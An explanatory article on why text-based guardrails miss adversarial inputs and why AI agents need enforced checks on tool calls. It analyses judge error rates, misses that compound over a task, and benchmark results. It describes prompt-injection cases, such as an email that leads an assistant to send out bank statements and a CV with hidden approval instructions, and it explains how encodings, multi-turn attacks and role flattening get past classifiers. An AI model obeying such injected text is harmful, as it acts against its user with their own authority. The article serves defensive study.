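# Why adversarial inputs get past text guardrails, and why tools without enforced rules leave AI agents exposed

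## How an agent acts, and where the checks sit

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent combines such a model with an ordinary program that runs it in a loop and acts on part of what it writes. To send an email or move money, the model writes a *tool call*, a message in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with, and the program carries it out. Agents now query databases, edit files, run commands and make payments this way. Anything a tool call changes or transmits outside the conversation is a *side effect*, whether or not anyone intended it.

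Many of the safeguards around agents were developed for chatbots, where any harm lay in the reply. They work by checking text, which makes them a target for *adversarial inputs*, texts written to make a model or its safeguards behave against the wishes of the operator or the user. When such an input succeeds against an agent, the harm can go beyond a bad reply to an action such as a bank transfer. Whether the transfer goes through depends on the checks between the text and the transfer.

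### One request from start to finish

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of the checks that run while an agent works, uses the example of an assistant that handles one person's email and payments with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Suppose we add a third tool that reads the inbox, and the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice the plumber sent this morning and tell him the money is on its way.

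The model works from its *context*, which is all the text the software hands it at a given turn. The context opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Descriptions of the tools go there too, in a syntax the model has met in training. After them comes the user's request. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides what follows into five steps:

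1. The software sends the model the request, along with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The software runs the tool with the arguments in the call.
4. The software sends the tool's output back to the model.
5. The model returns a final reply, or more tool calls.

Paying the plumber's invoice takes several turns of the loop. The model proposes a call that reads the inbox, and the software runs it and adds the plumber's email to the context, which now holds text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. The model proposes a `transfer` of $180 to the plumber, and the software makes the payment and adds a confirmation to the context. The model then proposes a call to `send_email`, which the software also runs. Finally, the model writes a sentence or two telling the user that everything is done. The user sees only that message unless the interface displays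 the intermediate steps.

The model never contacts the bank directly; it proposes actions, which the software then executes. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a runtime (the software that runs the agent) around this division, so that the host application has to authorise each action the model proposes. But according to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), most current agent software executes the model's calls with little or no checking first.

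Developers commonly turn on what OpenAI calls strict mode, which reliably makes every call fit the declared format, so `amount` will be a number and `to` will be present. This check is easy to overrate, because it doesn't test whether the user meant to pay this person this amount. The same guide offers more useful advice, which is to keep the model from filling in arguments that the software already knows. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, the refund tool can take the order number from the menu. Adversarial text then can't get the model to change the order number, because the model doesn't supply it.

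### Six places for a check

A check can sit at several points along this path, and the points differ in what a check can work on there.

| Check | Where it sits | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instruction | At the top of the context | The model's handling of everything that follows |
| Trained refusal | In the model itself | Whatever the model is about to write |
| Input classifier | In front of the model | The user's message and, in some systems, retrieved content |
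| Output classifier | Behind the model | The reply, usually the final one |
| Policy wrapper | Between a tool call and its execution | The tool's name, the arguments, a record of earlier calls |
| Account permissions | At the service behind the tool | The credential that comes with the call |

System-prompt instructions, trained refusals, and input and output classifiers all work on text and are commonly called *prompt-level guardrails*. For example, an operator might write in the system prompt that the assistant must never send personal data to strangers. Microsoft, in announcing its Agent Control Specification (an open format for rules on agents), describes such instructions as useful but not enforceable, because they share one stream with user input, retrieved content and possibly an attacker's text. Developers train a model to refuse by using examples. No separate code holds the rule,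 so nobody can read it or prove that it will apply next time.

Classifiers are separate models that score a text as acceptable or not. *Judges* include both classifiers and language models that score a text or a proposed action. A judge makes a *miss* when it lets something harmful through and a *false block* when it stops something legitimate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes input checks that can run before the agent starts or in parallel with it. Running a check in parallel saves time, but the agent starts work before the check finishes.

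A *policy wrapper* is code outside the model that every tool call must pass through, and that allows, changes or refuses the call by a stated rule. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback that contains hostile instructions, and the model responds with a database command that reads out the user table and deletes the audit log. Logging software would record the attempt only after it happened. Their system, AEGIS, suspends the call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. They state that AEGIS does not defend against attacks that bypass it, for instance by calling the tool directly.

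The last check is the permissions of the account that the tool uses. These apply no matter what the model writes, so a bank login that can only view balances cannot be used to move money. But they don't take into account what the agent has already done. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for Slack, the workplace chat service. An agent can safely use the token to post a meeting summary, but once it has read a confidential document, it could use the same token to leak it. The access-control system still checks only whether the credential may use the resource. A wrapper can take the earlier reading into account if someone has built it to keep track.

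Where a check sits and how it decides are separate choices. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, each tool call passes through this classifier, which is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A second check, which Anthropic explained earlier in 2026, scans what tools return before it enters the context. The classifier on tool calls sits where a policy wrapper would, in front of the action, but it makes judgments that can be wrong instead of enforcing a fixed rule.

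### Whose text it is

Adversarial inputs fall into two groups according to who wrote them. A *jailbreak* comes from the user, who wants to get the model past its restrictions. A *prompt injection* sits in content that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and its author has no authority over the agent. People often confuse the two terms. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

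The distinction matters because a prompt injection makes the user the victim. A user who jailbreaks the email assistant is misusing a tool that already acts for them. In a prompt injection, a stranger uses the user's authority. The plumber's email, or one that looks like it, contains a line asking for last month's bank statements. The assistant is allowed to read the statements and send mail, so it does both. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a program with privileges that someone without them can steer.

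If the user had typed that same line, it would have been an ordinary request, though perhaps an unwise one. The only difference is the line's *provenance*, the record of where a text came from and so whose authority it carries. A judge that receives the line without its provenance cannot tell whether it came from the user.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In his example, a candidate with no access to a recruiter's CV-scoring tool hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

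The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. *Parameterised queries* prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight. He thinks both can lower the risk but doubts that either will remove it. He advises designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also endorses the rule of thumb that a model reading a stranger's text should hold no more privileges than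 the stranger. Applied strictly, the rule would take `transfer` away from the assistant as soon as it opened the plumber's email, so following it can make an assistant much less convenient.

### Tool arguments and the edge of the language layer

The *language layer* consists of the prompts and replies that text guardrails check. Tool calls execute outside it. Tool arguments fall in between, because they are part of a tool call but can contain text written for a person to read. The model writes the `body` of an email just as it writes a reply, but often no output filter checks it. The assistant could put the user's account number in an email to the plumber, and a filter that checks only the final reply would miss it if that reply just told the user the email had been sent.

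*Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, about its own guardrail product, lists the gaps that remain when a developer checks only prompts and responses. The first is that "Tool parameters pass through unchecked." AWS recommends checks at three further points: on incoming data, on the arguments before a tool runs, and on what the tool returns.

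As of June 2026, a guardrail in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, could scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output, according to Microsoft's documentation. The two tool scans were still in preview and available only for agents. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a filter for violent content on input and output but not on tools. The filter scans the user's question and the final answer, but not what the agent sends to the tool or what the tool returns. A stricter filter on the underlying model would not help, because the agent's guardrail replaces the model's entirely.

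The gap is wider in systems with several agents. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs the input check only for the first agent in the chain and the output check only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a manager agent hands the plumber's invoice to a payments agent in the middle of the chain, the payments agent may get neither check. OpenAI tells developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect. That is sound advice, but a developer who has turned on an "input guardrail" and an "output guardrail" could reasonably think no more checks are needed.

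### Three policies for the assistant

Ray's assistant works under three policies. It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. It must not transfer more than a set total to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

A program can check the cap exactly. It keeps one running total for each recipient and each day, and when the model proposes a transfer of amount *v*, it allows the call only if

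*spent + v ≤ c*

where *spent* is the total so far and *c* is the cap. With a cap of $500, a transfer of $300 in the morning goes through and one of $250 to the same person in the afternoon does not. The date has to come from a trusted clock, as Ray specifies, since a call that carried its own date could start a fresh total. Revocation is simpler still: the program needs to remember one fact, that the user has withdrawn access, and refuse every call to send after that. This works neatly if the user revokes access with a button. If the user does it by writing a sentence in the chat, something first has to interpret the sentence.

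One line of code can check whether a recipient is on a list, but the policy on personal data needs a different kind of check because code can't reliably determine whether a text contains such data. Patterns catch some of it, and AEGIS has patterns for eleven types, including card numbers and email addresses. But no pattern will recognise that "the woman at number 12 who has just started chemotherapy" identifies someone. The operator needs a judge for such cases, and Ray treats this judge as fallible from the outset.

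An operator can avoid the judge by adopting a cruder rule. The sample policy that Microsoft supplies with its specification checks the arguments of `send_email` and blocks any recipient outside the organisation, whatever the message contains. A program can enforce this rule without error, but the rule would also stop the assistant from telling the plumber that his money is on the way. An operator who wants a useful assistant will therefore probably still need a judge.

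Three questions about this assistant remain. Why do judges miss things they should catch, especially when someone has written the input to get past them? What can an attacker or a simple mistake do through `transfer` if it has no wrapper, or if the wrapper's rule permits something its developers meant to forbid? Which effects of the assistant's calls would a person not discover even by reading the whole conversation?

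## What a missed detection is, and how misses add up

A judge that screens the assistant's outgoing emails will miss some harmful ones and block some harmless ones. An operator can't infer much about the damage from either error rate without also knowing how rare harmful calls are and how many of them an agent might make in a single task.

### Two error rates and a threshold

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items a judge lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of legitimate items it stops. A miss rate of 5% means five in every hundred harmful items get through, whether harmful items make up half the traffic or a millionth of it. Papers on detectors often report the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and call the false-block rate the false-positive rate.

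Most judges produce a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* at which the software starts to block. Ray prompted language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an action was to violate a policy, and the gate blocked any action rated at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful calls but also stops more legitimate ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the pairs of miss rate and false-block rate that a judge can reach, and the operator has to choose one of them. The *AUC*, the area under the curve in its usual form, is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful item above a random legitimate one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

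*PromptShield* (2025) measured the trade-off for Prompt Guard, a small injection classifier from Meta. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard missed 77% of injections and blocked 2.9% of legitimate items. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced false blocks to 1.0% but increased misses to 87%.

Newer detectors miss fewer injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while injected text tries to divert them. With the false-block rate held at 1%, the first Prompt Guard missed about 90% of injections, and the larger of its two successors missed 31%.

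### The best any judge could do

Such improvements have a limit. Suppose a judge can sort outgoing emails into three kinds but has no other information about them. The shares below are invented.

| Kind of email | Share of harmful emails | Share of legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes account numbers or statements | 60% | 1% |
| Mentions other personal details | 35% | 20% |
| Neither | 5% | 79% |

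It makes sense to start by blocking the kind of email that is most over-represented among harmful emails. Blocking only this first kind gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 1%. Blocking the second kind as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 21%. Blocking the first kind and a random half of the second gives a miss rate of 22.5% and a false-block rate of 11%. No rule based only on the kind of email can get misses down to 5% while blocking less than 21% of legitimate mail.

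Neyman and Pearson proved the general version of this in 1933. For a given miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks ranks items by their *likelihood ratio* (how common an item is among harmful cases, divided by how common it is among legitimate ones) and blocks those with the highest ratios. Ray applies the result to guardrails to argue that no rule, ensemble or wrapper can do better than this ranking without better information. In the example, suppose the judge's input also shows whether the user has written to the recipient before. If every harmful email of the second kind goes to a new address, and nine in ten of the legitimate ones go to old contacts, the operator can reach the same 5% miss rate with 3% false blocks.

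"Information" here means everything the judge receives before the call runs. A weak judge may be far from the frontier for the text it reads, so replacing it or averaging it with others can still help. Ray averaged the scores of three judges and got an AUC of 0.839, against 0.814 for the best of the three alone, but he did not test whether so small a difference could be due to chance. The theorem also assumes a fixed stream of proposed calls, but blocking a call can change what an agent proposes next.

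In another experiment, Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and made two versions of each, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from untrusted tool output. The call and the instruction were byte-for-byte identical in both versions, so a judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance at telling them apart. When Ray showed the judges where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, and a half-billion-parameter model did so in all 123. Provenance can therefore move the frontier a long way, but only for a judge capable of using it.

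Operators who don't trust one judge often add a second, hoping the miss rates will multiply. If two judges each miss 5% of harmful calls and their misses are independent, both miss the same call 0.25% of the time. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this with four language-model judges and a layer of fixed rules. Any two judges together were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the median correlation between their misses was 0.43. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 5% would both miss about 2.3% of harmful calls, roughly nine times the figure for independent judges. The rule layer plus one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09 independent layers. On this evidence, an operator with one judge should probably add fixed rules before adding a second judge.

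### One million calls a day

A service might handle a million tool calls a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and use a judge that misses 5% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful calls | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 legitimate calls | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The judge misses five harmful calls and stops 9,999 legitimate ones. Of its 10,094 blocks, 95 are correct, so its *precision*, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 1%. Precision is low because legitimate calls are so common that the 1% it wrongly blocks far outnumber the harmful calls it catches. For half the blocks to be correct, the judge could wrongly block only about 1 in 10,500 legitimate calls.

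If each block goes to a person for approval, that person will see about a hundred false alarms for every harmful call. The reviewer is unlikely to read the hundredth as carefully as the first. If the operator raises the threshold to reduce the reviewer's workload, the guardrail will miss more harmful calls.

Benchmarks hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of their prompts than of real traffic. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) used the error rates of a detector they had trained to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct at different ratios of benign prompts to injections. With 90 benign prompts to every 10 injections, 89% would be correct. With the same error rates but 999 benign prompts to every injection, a ratio they consider realistic, 7% would be.

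One remedy, suggested in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), is to check only high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the calls. Suppose that 10,000 of the million calls are transfers and that all 100 harmful calls are among them. A judge that screens only transfers would still catch 95 of the harmful calls and would block only 99 legitimate ones, so about half its blocks would be correct. This result depends on all the harmful calls being transfers. The judge would miss any that were not, because it would not screen them.

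### Twenty steps in a row

An agent makes many calls in the course of a task, and one miss can be enough. Let *q* be the share of steps that are harmful, *b* the judge's miss rate and *H* the number of steps. A given step does damage if it is harmful and the judge misses it, which has probability *qb*. The chance that all *H* steps pass without damage is *(1 − qb)^H*, so the chance of at least one harmful call getting through is

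*1 − (1 − qb)^H*

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 steps, the chance of at least one miss is about 64% if every step is harmful and about 10% if one step in ten is. The first case is roughly what happens when an attacker has taken over the agent and keeps trying. At the base rate of the million-call service, the chance is about 1 in 10,000 per task. A million calls a day make up 50,000 such tasks, so about five tasks a day contain a miss.

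The formula can also give the highest miss rate the operator can accept from the judge. If every step is harmful and the operator will accept a 5% chance of damage over the 20 steps, the judge can miss at most about 0.26% of steps, one-twentieth of the earlier rate.

Ray states the conditions explicitly. Each step must have the same probability of being harmful, whatever happened at the other steps. Given whether a step is harmful, what the judge sees at that step must be independent of what it sees at the others. The operator must apply the same rule at every step and make any random choice afresh each time. Blocking a step must not affect what the agent proposes next.

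These conditions often won't hold for real agents. If an attacker gets the agent to propose the identical harmful call 20 times and the judge gives it the same score each time, the judge will block either all 20 attempts or none. The chance that at least one gets through then stays at 5% instead of rising to 64%. An attacker who rewords the call after each block may do better than the formula predicts.

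A cruder bound, which doesn't assume independence, is that the chance of damage is at most *Hqb*. This gives 10% when one step in ten is harmful, almost the same as the formula. When every step is harmful, it gives 100%, which is no help because a probability can't be higher than that anyway.

Even the cruder bound needs a miss rate that applies to the steps in question. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the sequences of actions it evaluates, so a rate measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another. The argument is mathematical and had not yet been tested with live judges on real agent evaluations. Still, operators have a reason to measure the judge again when they change the model behind an agent.

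False blocks accumulate over a task too. At a false-block rate of 1% per call, a legitimate task of 20 calls has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once, under the same independence assumptions. Liu measured this effect by replaying AgentDojo's correct tool calls with no attack present. A detector from the security company ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, which stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard, another detector, flagged almost the same share of outputs, 29.5%, but stopped only 59.8% of tasks. Its errors must have clustered in fewer tasks, a kind of dependence that the formula leaves out. One of the outputs PIGuard flagged was a message confirming that the user's password had been updated.

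### Twenty-three judges on one benchmark

Ray had 23 current judges, including open, commercial and dedicated guard models, score the same 132 strings from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were legitimate tasks that a user might set, and 35 were harmful goals that an attacker might inject. AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not reliably better, and no judge was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 0.813. With so few strings, though, the test could easily have missed real differences. Ray estimates that detecting a gap of 0.05 in AUC would take roughly 270 to 2,000 strings, depending on which two judges are compared.

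He then set each judge's threshold using *conformal calibration*, which aims to keep the average miss rate below a target without assuming how the scores are distributed. The method sorts *n* harmful examples by score and sets the threshold at the score of the example whose position, counting up from the lowest score, is *(n + 1)* times the target, rounded down. If that position is zero, the gate blocks everything.

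With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything because the test was too small. Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 harmful examples. The method ranks these examples by suspicion score, starting with the lowest, and sets the threshold at a position equal to 5% of one more than the number of examples, rounded down. With so few examples, that is zero however good the judge is, and it would have taken 19 to get a different result. At a 10% target the position is one, so the threshold drops to the lowest suspicion score among the harmful examples. For Gemma-2-9B, this meant missing about 1% of harmful items and blocking 78% of legitimate ones (uncertainty range 66% to 90%). At a 20% target, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper end of the uncertainty range was 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met.

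The 78% figure is more informative about the judge than the 5% result, but it depends heavily on one or two odd examples. More harmful examples would help, though an operator may need many of them. Ray's basic method holds a 20-step task to a 5% risk by dividing that target by 20, which allows 0.25% per step. At that level, the operator needs 399 harmful examples before the method returns anything except "block everything". Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires a representative collection of whole tasks.

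*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) estimates that it takes about 59 separate harmful cases, with no misses, to show that a judge's miss rate is at most 5%. A judge with a true miss rate of 5% has a 0.95^59 chance, just under 5%, of catching all 59. Catching all of 35 cases would show only that the miss rate is probably below about 8%. Running the same case several times doesn't help. In the same paper, one judge's four misses were all on one task, and counting by task raised the upper limit on its error rate from 0.20 to about 0.37.

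A more basic problem with the test is that the judges saw bare instructions, without the tool calls, earlier steps and tool outputs that would surround them. The labels record who wrote each string, but the prompt asked how risky it was, and several of the attacker's goals look like things a user might want. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together, a 7-billion-parameter judge reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.81 on the AgentDojo strings. With a 10% miss target, it blocked only 3% of the legitimate calls in that set. I would not use either result to predict performance in a deployed agent, and the gap between them is a good reason to test a judge on the calls it will screen.

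### Why a headline score hides the miss rate

Vendors and papers usually describe a judge with a single number. When harm is rare, the least useful such number is accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. In the million-call example, the judge is 99.0% accurate, but a judge that allowed every call would be 99.99% accurate with a miss rate of 100%.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it better for comparing judges, but it averages over every possible threshold and an operator uses only one. Two ROC curves can have the same area under them and still cross. In Ray's test, three judges with AUCs close to 0.81 had visibly different curves in the region of few false blocks, where most operators would want to operate. Of two detectors Shire and Kim trained, the one with the slightly higher overall AUC (0.998 against 0.997) did worse when they counted only false-block rates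 below 10%. That detector also scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection rate, yet it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics they had collected from public sources.

Knowing the threshold isn't enough either, because the same number can mean different things in different versions of a detector. When Shire and Kim trained that detector five times, changing only the random seed, the threshold that maximised F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed about equally well. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, complain that published evaluations often don't disclose the threshold, or tune it separately for each dataset. They were testing their own company's product, so they have an interest in making rivals' figures look unreliable. But the complaint is fair, because a detector tuned for each benchmark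 will look better than it would with the single threshold that a deployment has to use.

Ray suggests stating the requirement as a pair of rates, for instance a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% false blocks. A buyer can check a judge against those rates, provided the test resembles the buyer's own traffic. The resemblance matters because a judge's miss rate can differ greatly between test sets. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the harmful calls in Ray's set of 60 while blocking 9% of the legitimate ones. On the AgentDojo strings, its false-block rate was almost the same, at 10%, but its miss rate was 46%.

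Liu found a much larger gap between benchmarks. With false blocks held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark built from emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across the detectors in the study, rank on one of these benchmarks barely predicted rank on the other. False-block rates were more consistent. Detectors that often flagged harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in a second agent benchmark as well. An operator can therefore estimate the false-block rate reasonably well by running a detector on a few days of ordinary traffic. The miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which attacks the attacker chooses.

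## Why classifiers miss inputs designed to be missed

A miss rate is an average over a collection of inputs, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random from that collection. Suppose there are a thousand ways to word an email that asks the assistant for the user's bank statements, and the judge misses fifty of them. A test that samples the wordings evenly will measure a miss rate of 5%. But an attacker who finds one of the fifty can send it to everyone who uses the assistant, and for those emails the miss rate is 100%.

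An attacker may not need long to find a wording that the classifier misses. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of success. Small variations on a failed wording will often fail too, which slows the attacker down, but the attacker also learns something from each failure about what to change. Companies publish many *guard models* (classifiers built to screen prompts and replies) for anyone to download, so an attacker can sometimes make all the attempts on a private copy, where the operator can't see them.

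An operator needs to know how often a judge misses ordinary harmful inputs and how hard it is to find an input that the judge misses. Most benchmarks measure only how often it misses ordinary ones. Finding an input that gets past the judge is easier than benchmark scores suggest, for four reasons: the attack may come from a source unlike the judge's training data, the judge may read something different from what the model reads, the harm may not be in the words, and the attacker may adapt to the judge.

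### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

Developers usually test a classifier by pooling several datasets, training on most of the pool and testing on the rest. Every test prompt then comes from a dataset also used in training. This makes the test too easy, especially when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless text. If all the emails from one company's archive are harmless, a classifier can label them correctly by learning to recognize the archive.

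*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes this help. The tester trains the classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text.

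On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means the chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The loss varied widely between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset's source out of training, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% for one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% for another. Results also depended on the model underneath the probe. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while a probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model detected none. Both probes looked nearly perfect on the ordinary test, so an operator couldn't have predicted either result from it.

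Some of the fall in AUC may come from the method, because Fomin pooled scores from classifiers trained separately for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not share a scale. That explanation is little help to an operator facing a new kind of attack, who has no labelled examples with which to reset the threshold.

It is less clear what the probes relied on. A classifier trained to name a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, so information about the source was available. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the detector, Fomin classed 14 as dataset-specific shortcuts. But removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 cause the gap. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst of the seven deleted the directions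 in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, which suggests that the signals that identify a prompt's source partly overlap with those that identify an attack.

Released guard models may have the same weakness. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Young reports detection rates of 54–91% on the public prompts and 3–50% on the new ones. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

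The 3% appears to be the average across all ten guards for one category of new prompt. The lowest figure that Young lists for any single guard across all the new prompts is 24%. The two sets also have different proportions of harmless prompts. A guard should allow about 500 of the public prompts and 10 of the new ones, so a guard that blocked nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set.

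Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each model caught. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so it did get much worse at detecting them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its detection hardly changed, even though its overall accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

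The strongest guards may have done so much worse on the new prompts because their developers trained them on the public prompts or similar ones. Young raises this possibility but says the test can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young designed many of them to look like legitimate professional requests, and only ten are direct requests for something dangerous. Distinguishing these explanations would require a larger set of new prompts written as plainly as the old ones.

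Young recommends judging guards by the size of this gap. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 did best by that measure, falling only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a guard's final score matters more to an operator than the size of its drop, and 49.7% is poor.

### The judge and the model read different things

Operators who run a classifier on every message want it to be small and fast, but the model it protects is often larger and can understand text that the classifier can't. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) tested existing defences on requests disguised with a common text encoding. Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the requests, while Llama Guard 4, a larger language model, caught all of them.

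Software can undo such a disguise before the text reaches the classifier. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, do this in a small guard designed to answer in under 100 milliseconds. They report that without this step, encoded prompts look much like harmless ones to their classifier. The step takes little computation and is worth including, but it covers only the disguises that the developers thought of.

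Larger judges weren't reliably better in Young's test either. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version (59.9% vs. 48.4%), but it also blocked more than a third of harmless prompts, while the larger version blocked fewer than 3%. Because the two versions had different trade-offs between misses and false blocks, the smaller one's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

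Guards may also receive less of the conversation than the model does. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, classifies guards by whether they examine individual tokens, a whole prompt or reply, or the full session. A guard that examines one prompt at a time can't detect a harmful request that only becomes apparent over several turns. If a guard accepts less text than the model, the software has to cut or split longer text, so the guard may never receive a whole instruction at once.

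Test results in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much the form of an attack can matter. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, let through 3.3% of the hand-written jailbreaks but 96.2% of the prompts from a multi-turn attack. Missing context may not be the reason, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. Prompt Guard stopped every multi-turn prompt but missed every prompt in a multilingual set. An attacker who can try several methods needs only the one that a particular guard handles worst.

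For agents, I think the most serious difference is how the software presents the conversation to the judge. Many guards were built for chats in which a user and an assistant take turns. An agent's context also contains tool descriptions, tool calls and tool outputs, sometimes several in a row. To fit this into a two-person chat, the software has to drop some of it or assign it to one of the two speakers. If it puts the plumber's email under the user's name, the email looks to the judge like a user's request for bank statements, and training can't fix that because the input no longer shows who wrote it.

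Fomin found that Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 can't represent tool descriptions or conversations in which the roles don't alternate, so his comparison has no results for them on attacks made through tools. He attributes this to their architecture and says more training data alone wouldn't fix it. On injections hidden in emails and other documents, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, Llama Guard caught 27.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, caught 7.1%.

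A probe avoids part of the problem because it reads the activations of a model that has processed the conversation in full. At a false-block rate of 3.7%, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%, Fomin's probe caught 53.1% of the same injections. It caught 91.5% of the attacks through tools in InjecAgent, but that figure is hard to interpret because InjecAgent contains only attacks. A probe that flagged every conversation with a tool call would score 100%. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model from another company usually don't have.

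Finally, a guard built from a chat model can answer a harmful request instead of classifying it, which Young found in two of the ten guards. An automated check for long conversational answers flagged 13.6% of responses from one NVIDIA guard and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. When a guard answers the request, the software that called it receives prose instead of a verdict. If the software treats anything other than "unsafe" as permission to continue, the harmful request gets through. Blocking the request whenever the verdict is unreadable would avoid this, but it would also block some harmless requests.

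### When the harm isn't in the words

Even a better classifier could not identify some attacks from their wording alone, because only their source distinguishes them from legitimate requests. For example, a request for bank statements is legitimate when it comes from the user but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email.

Ray summarises the results for the 123 matched pairs of tool calls from the previous section as a *concordance*. This is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the unauthorised version the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. A judge that ignores the source of the instruction gets 0.5.

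| Size of judge | Concordance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.500 | every pair tied |
| 3 billion | 0.561 | 0.533 to 0.589 |
| 7 billion | 0.967 | 0.939 to 0.988 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge in the middle row never ranked a pair the wrong way round, so whenever the source changed its scores, it changed them in the right direction. But the judge gave both inputs in most pairs the same score, so no threshold could have made it block the attack and allow the user's own request in those pairs.

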